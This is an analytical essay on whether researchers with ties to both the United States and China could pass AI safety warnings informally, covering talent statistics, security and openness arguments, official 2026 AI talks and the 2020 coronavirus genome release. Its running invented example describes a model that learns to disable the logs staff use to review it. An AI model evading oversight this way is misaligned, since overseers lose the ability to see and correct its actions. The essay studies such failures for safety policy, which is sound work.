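# Researchers with ties to both the United States and China as informal channels for AI safety warnings

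## The researchers concerned and what a warning between them would contain

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the people who build it know both countries first-hand. American laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta employ large numbers of researchers who grew up or took their first degrees in China. Some senior people at Chinese companies, including Tencent and Moonshot AI, previously studied or worked in the United States. Former classmates, co-authors and colleagues now work for competing companies in countries that are political rivals.

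If a laboratory in the United States or China discovered that a type of AI system behaves dangerously, a researcher there might warn a friend at a laboratory in the other country, whose systems could have the same fault. This would be an informal channel, meaning communication between individuals that no government or employer has set up or authorised. The warning might breach an employment contract or a law. Judging whether anyone would send it, and whether it would arrive in a usable form, requires evidence. A researcher's Chinese degree or American job is not enough to establish either, and it is not a sign of disloyalty.

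Researchers with ties to both countries are AI researchers whose education, work, family or close colleagues span the United States and China, whatever their citizenship. They fall into three overlapping groups: Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories, academics who work with people in both countries, and returnees at Chinese firms. Returnees are Chinese researchers who studied or worked abroad and then took a job in China.

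### Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories

Most statistics on these researchers come from the author lists of one annual conference, NeurIPS, which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, the think tank that began the series, treats researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top fifth of the field and assigns each a country of origin based on where they took their undergraduate degree. By that measure, China's share of top researchers rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022. Among those working in the United States in 2022, 38 per cent were of Chinese origin and 37 per cent of American origin, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, which matches MacroPolo's combined figure of 75 per cent.

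The country where a researcher earned an undergraduate degree is a rough proxy for origin. It excludes someone born in Shanghai who went to college in California, includes a foreigner who studied in Beijing, and doesn't show citizenship. News reports often call the people it includes "Chinese-born" or simply "Chinese".

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors who had a Chinese first degree and were working at an American institution that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points,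 and the result does not cover younger people who never came, because everyone in the sample had reached the United States by 2019.

The newest edition of the series, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), also covers those younger people. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang wrote it after MacroPolo closed and kept MacroPolo's method. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of those authors. According to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), the career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own. The Economist separately analyzed a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

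| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% | about 50% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Of those with a first degree in China, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

The two counts for 2025 differ by several points, perhaps because authors who fill in a complete career history are not typical. The 2022 figures also vary a little between publications. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China. All the sources show that a growing majority of researchers who start in China remain there, while a large number still work abroad. The percentages imply that about 1,800 of the 10,280 people in the Carnegie sample took a first degree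 in China and now work outside it.

One figure from this study became distorted as news outlets repeated it. Ma and Yang report that the balance between the two countries was 30 to 1 in 2025, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. They explain that the earlier ratio means 46 people of Chinese origin were working in the United States for every one person of American origin working in China. It compares two stocks of people at one moment. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) put it as 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every one in China who "made the opposite journey", which is defensible if the reader understands that the one is an American. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) changed it to one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.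 The ratio does not count returnees, so someone who took a first degree in Beijing, a doctorate in Pittsburgh and a job back in Beijing appears on neither side of it. The IANS wording makes it sound like a rate of return, which would make returnees very rare.

A web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0, is also wrong and best ignored. It puts 72 per cent of China-educated researchers in the United States and only 11 per cent in China. Both figures contradict the Carnegie count and The Economist's, and the closing notice on MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* rules out any new work on the archived site.

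Conference papers are a weak guide to the companies that build the most advanced systems. The Economist cautions that America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, whereas Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. Only scattered counts exist for the laboratories themselves. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports, citing a memo, that when Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining, seven of whom were born in China. The often-repeated claim that half of the laboratory's staff are from China comes from a different document, a leaked staff list. The Economist also looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Those contributors included marketing, design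 and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher.

### Returnees at Chinese firms

Yang Zhilin is the best-known returnee in Chinese AI. Yang graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, then took a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, leading widely cited papers there with some of the field's most influential researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang write that Yang returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Another researcher of the same name left the American company Anthropic for Google in 2025. Anyone mapping these networks from lists of names would have mistaken the two for one person, though they work for different companies on different sides of the Pacific.

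Universities have drawn senior people too. Song-Chun Zhu, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up posts at Chinese universities in 2020, and Guo-Jun Qi, who had worked at IBM and Microsoft, made a similar move in 2025. Both have Chinese first degrees and American doctorates, according to Fowler, Dicker and Zhang in *Is China winning the AI talent race?*.

Chinese employers recruit such people openly. KrASIA describes ByteDance, the payments company Ant Group, Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao and the video company Kuaishou looking for returnees at NeurIPS. Beijing headhunters also approach Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that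 thousands of Chinese researchers across all academic fields are leaving the United States.

The Economist has the best measure of how many AI researchers return to China. It found that 12 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2019, and 28 per cent in 2025. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30 per cent go back, an estimate based on acquaintances. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up found a lower rate, ten out of 100, because it counted departures among people who already had a place at an American institution. Those ten were senior, however. Two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

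DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025, is the Chinese company with the most closely studied staff. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the people credited on its first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 49, or about a quarter, had been affiliated with an American institution at some time, 31 of them for a single year. Their *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, 2026) extended the count to seven papers and 356 authors, 271 of whom had known affiliations. Of those 271, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only Chinese affiliations, and 80 (close to 30 per cent) had an American one at some point. Most of the 80 are now in China.

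These figures count the addresses researchers gave on their publications, so they don't show what share of DeepSeek's staff trained in America. An address may reflect a degree, a job or a short visit, and a catalogue can attach one person's papers to another person with the same name. The current American affiliations in the 2025 study include a children's hospital and a drug company, which are unlikely employers for people building a language model and look like mistaken matches. The author lists also include people who labelled data or handled compliance. The Economist, counting degrees, found that none of R1's core contributors had one from outside China. Zegart and Johnston put the number of core contributors at 18, out of 194 people on the R1 paper. So DeepSeek employs some people with American experience, but the core contributors to its best-known model trained in China, and an American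 researcher with a warning for them could not count on finding a former classmate among them.

### Academics who work with both sides

Professors and their students form the third group. Metz and Tan report a study by the company alphaXiv, which found that the United States and China have produced more joint research since 2018 than any other two countries. Companies also take part in this research. Microsoft, which has long run laboratories in China, shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers, and Meta did so on at least 28.

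CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 50 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad collaborated internationally, compared with 38 per cent of the rest. China was the most common country of origin. The comparison covers all migrants and all international partners, and its data end in 2022, so it only indirectly supports the idea that Chinese-born researchers keep working with colleagues in China.

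Some researchers, such as Kaiming He, belong to more than one group. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual learning, a technique used in nearly all generative AI models. He now holds a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another post at Google DeepMind, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A tenured university post leaves a scientist freer to meet foreign colleagues, while the company post may give access to findings unavailable to universities.

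### What a warning contains

A warning is information about a dangerous behaviour or failure that an AI system or method has shown, passed on so that others can guard against it. General worry about AI and gossip about a competitor's progress do not count. A warning can give up to four levels of detail, which can be illustrated with an invented case. A laboratory trains a model to write software, and the model learns to switch off the logs that staff use to review its actions.

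| Level of detail | What the sender might say in the invented case |
|---|---|
| That something went wrong | "We stopped a training run because of a safety problem." |
| What kind of failure it was | "The model was switching off its own logs." |
| Under what conditions it occurs | "It started when we rewarded speed on long tasks and let the model edit its settings." |
| How to reproduce or fix it | The training set-up, the test that exposes the behaviour, and the change that stopped it. |

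At the first level, a recipient knows to be careful but not where to look. At the second, an engineer can write a test for the behaviour. At the third, a laboratory can judge whether its own training is at risk, and at the fourth, it can confirm and repair the problem. A researcher can convey the first two in a remark over dinner, but the fourth usually requires documents or code.

The more useful a detail in a warning is, the more sensitive it tends to be. Describing the conditions under which an AI failure occurs often means describing the training method, which a company may regard as one of its most valuable secrets. Instructions for reproducing a failure can also help someone who wants to cause it. But a fix can be as simple as "do not let the model edit its settings", which reveals little about how the model works.

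More detail also makes a warning easier to check, because a recipient who has the test can run it without having to trust the sender. Friendship matters most when a warning is vague, since a recipient told only that something went wrong can examine nothing but the sender's reputation, and may wonder whether a competitor is trying to slow them down.

Private ties matter only for findings that are unpublished or published late. When a laboratory posts a finding, researchers in Beijing can read it on the same day as researchers in San Francisco, and a friend's message can at most prompt them to read it. If the laboratory waits six months, others may train their systems in the same way during that time, and a private warning would reach them sooner. If it never publishes, or describes the kind of failure but not the conditions under which it occurs, personal contact may be the only source for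 the missing information.

Some knowledge is never written down, such as which experiments failed or which published results experienced people distrust. A scholar named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this "the tacit layer" in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), and says it stops moving when people stop moving. Li expects well-connected senior researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. The need for private warnings may also be uneven. If American laboratories are more secretive than Chinese ones, as The Economist suggests, they hold more of the unpublished findings.

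### The steps from a discovery to a response

For a private warning to do any good, someone must know of the danger, be willing to speak, and have a contact in the right place. The contact must then believe the message and be able to act on it.

If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an even chance of success, independently of the others, one attempt in 32 would work. With twenty pairs of friends trying independently, the chance that at least one message got through would be about 47 per cent. But real attempts are not independent. Colleagues in the same laboratory learn of a danger together or not at all, and a new law or a well-publicised arrest can silence every pair in the same week. The number of people with ties to both countries therefore overstates the number of independent routes.

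Fewer researchers would know of a danger to warn about than the migration figures suggest. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors, who would not normally hear of a failure in a company's unreleased model. Even within a company, only one team may know of it. Career data also does not show who would be willing to give a warning, because that depends on what people fear and what they think they owe their employers, their friends and the public.

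The statistics are also only weak evidence of which researchers in the two countries are in touch. Two people who studied at Tsinghua in the same decade may never have met, and a joint paper from 2019 may have led to a lasting friendship or to no further contact. Contacts also vary by company. Someone who knew Yang, the head of Moonshot, at Carnegie Mellon has a way to reach him, while there are fewer such connections to DeepSeek's core team.

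Whether a recipient believes a warning depends on how detailed it is, on the sender's standing and on how the recipient views the sender's motives. The recipient's ability to act on it depends mostly on rank. A founder or chief scientist can delay a training run or order new tests, so the few returnees in senior posts may have influence out of proportion to their share of the workforce. A junior engineer who receives the same warning has to persuade a manager, who will first ask where it came from.

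## Three views on whether these ties help safety

People who write about contact between American and Chinese scientists disagree about whether it improves safety. Advocates of openness value it because researchers who trust each other can keep talking when their governments do not. Security officials see the same relationships as a way for secrets to leave American laboratories. Advocates of official channels think friendships are too unreliable for warnings about dangerous AI systems, and want governments and companies to agree in advance how to deliver them.

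Few if any proponents of these views have discussed the case of a researcher privately warning a friend in the other country about an AI failure. Their arguments concern scientific exchange, espionage and diplomacy. Applying those arguments to warnings takes extra steps, which are often the weakest part of the case.

### Personal ties as a safety asset

Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, makes the most direct argument for research contacts in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Li writes that policy cooperation broke down after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but that cooperation on AI governance research "did not collapse; it intensified". Universities and private foundations can pay for joint risk assessments without a diplomatic agreement. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on political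 leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term.

Yaqi Li gives several reasons why the research contacts lasted. One is that both countries face the same danger: "A misaligned system developed in San Francisco poses risks to users in Shanghai". A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. As the two countries' systems become more alike, they become prone to the same failures, so each side gains more from knowing what the other has found. Another reason is that AI has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments, so researchers in contact with each other do some of that work.

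The claim that the systems are becoming more alike has some support. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, Huxiu, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. With that lead, the American model would win about 55 per cent of the time. But the votes measure which answers people like, and two models with equally popular answers may fail in different ways.

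The essay's remaining reason concerns people who have passed through the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Former members and affiliates have gone on to Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute, American think tanks and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Yaqi Li calls their relationships "connective tissue" and expects them to provide other routes if a government closes one. Experts from both countries have also used a series of Track II meetings, which are organised talks between non-officials, to write a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side. Shared definitions would help with warnings too, because an engineer who hears that a model "deceived" its testers needs to know whether it gave a false answer or hid what it was doing.

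In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026), Denis Simon argues that personal ties serve American interests. Simon writes that Chinese graduates who go home often keep their American connections, and that these networks are "strategic assets" that help "trade, investment, and informal communication". Simon accepts that theft of intellectual property is a problem and proposes "smart openness", which would keep education and basic research open but tighten controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. Simon argues that under broad restrictions, the United States would lose talented people and China would be pushed to build up its own research where the United States could not see it.

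Together, the two arguments suggest a case for informal warnings, though neither is about warnings. A friend can raise a problem while it is still a suspicion, before any company or government has decided what to call it, and can be frank about a mistake that an employer would rather not admit. In the invented example of the model that switches off its own logs, the engineer who notices it might ask a former classmate, "Have you ever seen a model do this?" The classmate learns what kind of failure occurred, and the engineer may learn whether the problem is confined to one laboratory. This exchange would be hard to have through official alerts, because somebody must first decide that there is an incident to report.

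This case has two gaps. First, the network Yaqi Li describes consists largely of people who study AI policy, and they would not normally hear about a failure in an unreleased model. Its survival shows that relationships can last through a political freeze, but not that people use them to share unpublished technical findings. Second, Simon's exception for sensitive areas may cover the most advanced AI systems. If so, "smart openness" would protect conversation about basic research but leave the most urgent warnings under tight control.

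The China Focus essay acknowledges that trust is a further difficulty. Chinese institutes that work on AI governance tend to be closer to the state than American ones. This gives their researchers more influence over policy at home, but makes foreign colleagues wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal opinion or an official line. If the same is true of warnings, American researchers may find it hardest to trust the Chinese contacts who could do the most with one.

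### Personal ties as a route for secrets

Former officials made the security case to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. They said American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They were concerned that AI companies now hold technology worth spying on, while the government's defences against spies were built for other places.

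David Feith, a former State Department official, develops that point in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, where he calls for "a new counterintelligence map for the AI age". During the Cold War, much of America's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories, military sites and classified programmes. Private companies now own a large share of it, in AI laboratories, chip factories and data centres. Feith argues that China's agencies have "every reason to follow American innovation into those places", and that American security agencies must follow it there too. This would be a considerable change for researchers with ties to both countries. People in classified programmes expect to report their foreign contacts, but most staff at private AI companies took their jobs with no duty to report theirs to the government.

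The House Select Committee on China's *FULL HEARING* (2026) lists David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, among the witnesses on 25 June. Shedd told the committee that China's campaign to steal AI secrets "blends cyber espionage, human intelligence, academic collaboration" and commercial methods, as reported in IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. Human intelligence means information obtained from people. Shedd counts academic collaboration, which Yaqi Li regards as a safety asset, among the means of theft. The consultancy Gladstone AI went further in 2025, describing American laboratories as "perilously vulnerable to theft by China and its embedded network of spies" in a passage quoted by Legis1, a news service covering Congress.

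Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told the same committee in April that China is a "fast-following adversary" in AI that wants to overtake the United States by 2030. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) is about theft, but its description of China also matters for safety warnings. A company that is catching up benefits from knowing which experiments failed, because it can avoid repeating them. A warning such as "we tried this training method and the model became deceptive" is also a research result that may have cost the sender's employer a great deal of money.

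On 22 April a former CIA officer gave the Senate Judiciary Committee similar evidence about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets and used them to build a company (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). The engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files. His case shows that an insider at a leading laboratory can take valuable material, but it provides little evidence about whether a conversation between friends does comparable harm.

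These hearings were all about theft, so the argument against private warnings depends on two further claims. The first is that an employer cannot tell a warning from a leak. If a security team finds that an employee has messaged a competitor in Beijing about how a model was trained, it can read the message but cannot tell why the employee sent it. A thief could describe stolen details as a safety concern, and even an honest sender cannot control what the recipient does with the details. For the company, the safest rule is to forbid all such messages and have employees report dangers internally.

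A rule of that kind would catch far more innocent people than thieves. Suppose, for illustration, that employees have 1,000 technical conversations with colleagues in China and five of them leak secrets. A monitoring system that catches all five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 55 conversations, of which roughly one in eleven leaked anything. Security officials can reply that one theft may do more harm than fifty awkward interviews. Whether they are right depends especially on whether the innocent people then stop talking to colleagues in China.

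The second claim is that the Chinese authorities can pressure researchers through their relatives. Even a researcher who wants no part in espionage may give in to protect a parent. People who make this claim often cite China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. But so many AI researchers in the United States come from China that having family there does not identify the few under pressure, which is one reason proposals for staff vetting are contentious.

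*US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at the June hearing described decades of technology theft, while others cautioned against sweeping anti-China measures. One of the three witnesses, John C. Yang, leads the civil rights organisation Asian Americans Advancing Justice. Someone can accept that espionage is common and still think that suspicion based on ancestry is unfair and a poor way of finding spies.

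### Official channels in place of friendships

Advocates of official channels start from the experience of international crises, in which governments need to reach each other quickly and believe what they hear. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation that also studies crisis communication between nuclear powers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published in September, was a response to American plans for an incident line. Its full title includes the claim that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before such a crisis. The reasoning is that officials who have never spoken will struggle to interpret a sudden alarm from a rival, whatever equipment connects them.

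Kelly and colleagues argue for regular official talks, but this is not an argument against friendships, so the case against relying on personal ties has to rest on the known weaknesses of those ties. They are patchy, reaching Moonshot more easily than DeepSeek. Private conversations are also deniable, which may make it easier for a researcher to speak but leaves the friend who hears the warning with nothing to show a manager. Finally, these ties carry little weight because few researchers can commit their employers to anything, even to keeping a confidence.

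Some of the best evidence for this position comes from a China Focus essay by Yaqi Li, who otherwise defends research contacts. Li concedes that cooperation between researchers is taking place "precisely where it has the least direct policy influence". The experts who meet their Chinese counterparts and the experts who brief Congress mostly belong to separate professional circles. There is no procedure for bringing the joint glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. If a published glossary cannot reach the government, an informal warning seems unlikely to reach it either.

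But policy influence matters less for some warnings. An engineer who learns that a certain reward trains models to hide their actions can change the reward without involving officials. Officials are needed when a company has to delay a product or when several companies have to act together. Personal ties may therefore suit narrow technical problems better than crises, although a narrow problem left unfixed can turn into a crisis.

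Official channels also have weaknesses. A company would have to report a failure to its government before officials could warn the other side. Officials may then decide to say nothing, because admitting a failure could embarrass the country or reveal what its systems can do. They would also have to choose which incidents to pass on. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control in the period to August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day, according to Huxiu. If officials passed on every case, their counterparts would soon stop paying attention. If they reported only catastrophes, they might never share the early signs of one.

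### What official contact on AI amounts to

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but had not said publicly how the channel would work. Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year. Their May summit in Beijing led to a bilateral trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The summit did not establish an AI dialogue. Wang writes in Huxiu that the dialogue had never appeared as an item before the two governments announced their September agreements.

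Economic officials preparing for the September summit met in New York on the 20th and discussed a way to communicate about AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and the American trade representative for eight hours. Wang connects the talks with a CNN report published two days earlier. According to CNN, an AI chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship in the spring as carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the chatbot's output was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the talks, so Wang's only evidence for the connection is the timing.

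The cargo ship is still a useful example of what an official channel could do. Both governments had an interest in preventing a clash, and a call between capitals could have settled whether the report was true. A friendship between AI researchers would not have helped, because they would not have known about the operation. But when engineers at a laboratory see an unreleased model disabling its own logs, they know about the failure and the governments may not.

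The Washington summit produced the agreement itself. Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
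| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for SI incidents | The two countries agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The difference in wording may have no practical effect, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. But many researchers use the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and an official who read it that way might think ordinary failures did not qualify. Neither version of the sentence about the channel mentions AI companies. Berkowitz (2026) also reported the White House's November deadline in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

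Kelly and colleagues wrote, as the summit closed, that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

According to Wang's account in Huxiu, the two sides had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side could set the threshold for reporting by itself. Bessent was in charge on the American side, but China had not clearly said who would answer. China wanted equal terms, so that the United States could not define a serious incident for both countries. The talks also avoided the subject of American limits on chip exports. In Wang's phrase, the hotline is for crashes and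 has nothing to do with the race. Two days after the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to keep communicating through the government dialogue and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

Experts soon began discussing practical steps, including at a Brookings Institution event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two countries were building a direct channel for either to promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported the speech. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also planned to share good practices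 for evaluating and testing advanced models. That exchange could do more to prevent AI failures than the alerts, which may arrive without any test to run.

A few days later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance. Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how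 this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not require a company to report that a model had behaved dangerously in testing. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent did not mention a session of the AI dialogue in the interview that AsiaOne reported. Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and Bessent described America's lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

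### Where the views part

Advocates of openness value personal ties, and security officials fear them, because both groups believe such ties carry technical information well. Advocates of official channels doubt that the ties also carry warnings. Espionage cases are poor evidence against that doubt. A spy has a paymaster who asks for particular documents and rewards delivery, while a researcher who gives a warning takes a risk for no reward and may not know who needs to hear it. The same friendship could therefore be a good route for secrets and a bad one for warnings. Settling the question would take cases in which a scientist privately warned a foreign colleague about a danger and the colleague acted on the warning.

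Whether researchers can share a warning without revealing a secret depends largely on how much detail they give. Security officials have little reason to object if a researcher says only that a model switched off its logs, and advocates of openness such as Simon accept controls on the most sensitive technology. The hard cases lie between these, when the training method is one of the conditions behind a failure. Companies could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which facts about a failure their staff may share. But a company willing to do that could usually publish those facts, so private warnings would matter mainly at companies that had not decided what staff may share.

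Security officials can accept that scrutiny will stop some conversations and still think it is justified. Advocates of openness expect the loss to be much larger, because researchers who are unsure what the rules allow may avoid all contact, including legal contact. This loss would be hard to measure, because investigators can count the files an employee copied but not the warnings that researchers considered sending and did not. Evidence has to come from indirect signs, such as a fall in joint papers or scientists' own accounts of what they have given up.

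The last disagreement is about which country's restrictions block more warnings. American debates concentrate on American law and employers, but a warning also has to reach someone in China who is free to receive it and respond. Suppose American restrictions let through one warning in ten, and Chinese restrictions let through half of those. Five in a hundred would then arrive. Removing every Chinese restriction would raise that to ten, while removing every American one would raise it to fifty. If the two rates were swapped, removing every American restriction would raise it only to ten. The answer may also depend on which way the warning travels, since a researcher in Beijing who wants to warn a friend in California has to satisfy Chinese rules before American ones matter.

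## What happened in virology, gene editing, software security and nuclear weapons work

Scientists have privately warned foreign colleagues of dangers before, and a few of those exchanges can be reconstructed almost day by day from emails, interviews and testimony. In the best known of these, a virologist in Shanghai and a long-standing research partner in Sydney published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, although the Chinese authorities had forbidden it.

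### The coronavirus genome, January 2020

A laboratory that has a virus's genome, its complete genetic sequence, can design a test for the virus without a sample of it. By the last days of 2019, several Chinese laboratories knew that pneumonia patients in Wuhan had a new coronavirus similar to the one that caused SARS, a disease that killed 774 people in 2002–03. The company Vision Medicals had most of the genome by 27 December and alerted officials in Wuhan, according to the Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020).

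The National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, then barred laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release and to have four state laboratories identify the virus separately. Literary Hub's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19* gives a scientific reason for caution at one of these laboratories, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The first SARS genome, published in haste in 2003, had contained mistakes.

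Zhang Yongzhen's team at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center received a patient's sample on the afternoon of 3 January and had the genome by 2 a.m. on 5 January. The same day, Zhang told the health ministry that people should take precautions and sent the sequence to GenBank, a public database that the American government runs. TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out* notes that GenBank's record shows the submission date. But GenBank's staff can take days or weeks to process a submission, so the people who needed the sequence could not yet get it there.

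Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney, had worked with Zhang since 2012. The ban on publishing did not stop them from submitting a manuscript, and their joint paper reached the journal *Nature* on 7 January. On 10 January Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, tweeted that something was "very wrong" if journals had papers on the outbreak but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not have the information. Holmes rang him, and they decided to tell their Chinese contacts that they would release the sequence themselves if nobody in China did so within a day. Farrar's memoir, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know* (2023), places these calls on the Thursday night but also after the Friday tweet, so the exact order is uncertain.

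Holmes reached Zhang on the morning of 11 January, when Zhang was on a plane waiting to leave Shanghai for Beijing. Zhang asked for a minute to think, then agreed to publish the sequence. Holmes then realised he did not have it, and one of Zhang's colleagues emailed it to him. Andrew Rambaut, a biologist in Edinburgh who ran a website for virus researchers, posted it at 1.05 a.m. British time, 52 minutes after Holmes received it. Holmes had not checked that it was a coronavirus. Rambaut said he had known Holmes for years and trusted him and Zhang to know it was right to publish. The accompanying note, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (Holmes, 2020), credited a consortium led by Zhang.

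This message got through all five steps from discovery to response. It also had the highest level of detail, since any laboratory could build a test from it. Scientists in Thailand had already found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a test from the published sequence in seven to ten days.

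The time the friendship saved is harder to estimate. The post went up a little over six days after Zhang's team finished. Retrospective Chinese data suggest that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January, which at a steady rate means it roughly tripled every six days. The official laboratories published on 12 January, and the Associated Press reports that they hurried to do so only after Zhang's release. But Literary Hub reports that a team under George Gao, the head of China's CDC, had submitted sequences to another database, GISAID, on 9 January. Holmes and Zhang gained a day or two if those sequences would have come out anyway, and more if the authorities would have kept waiting.

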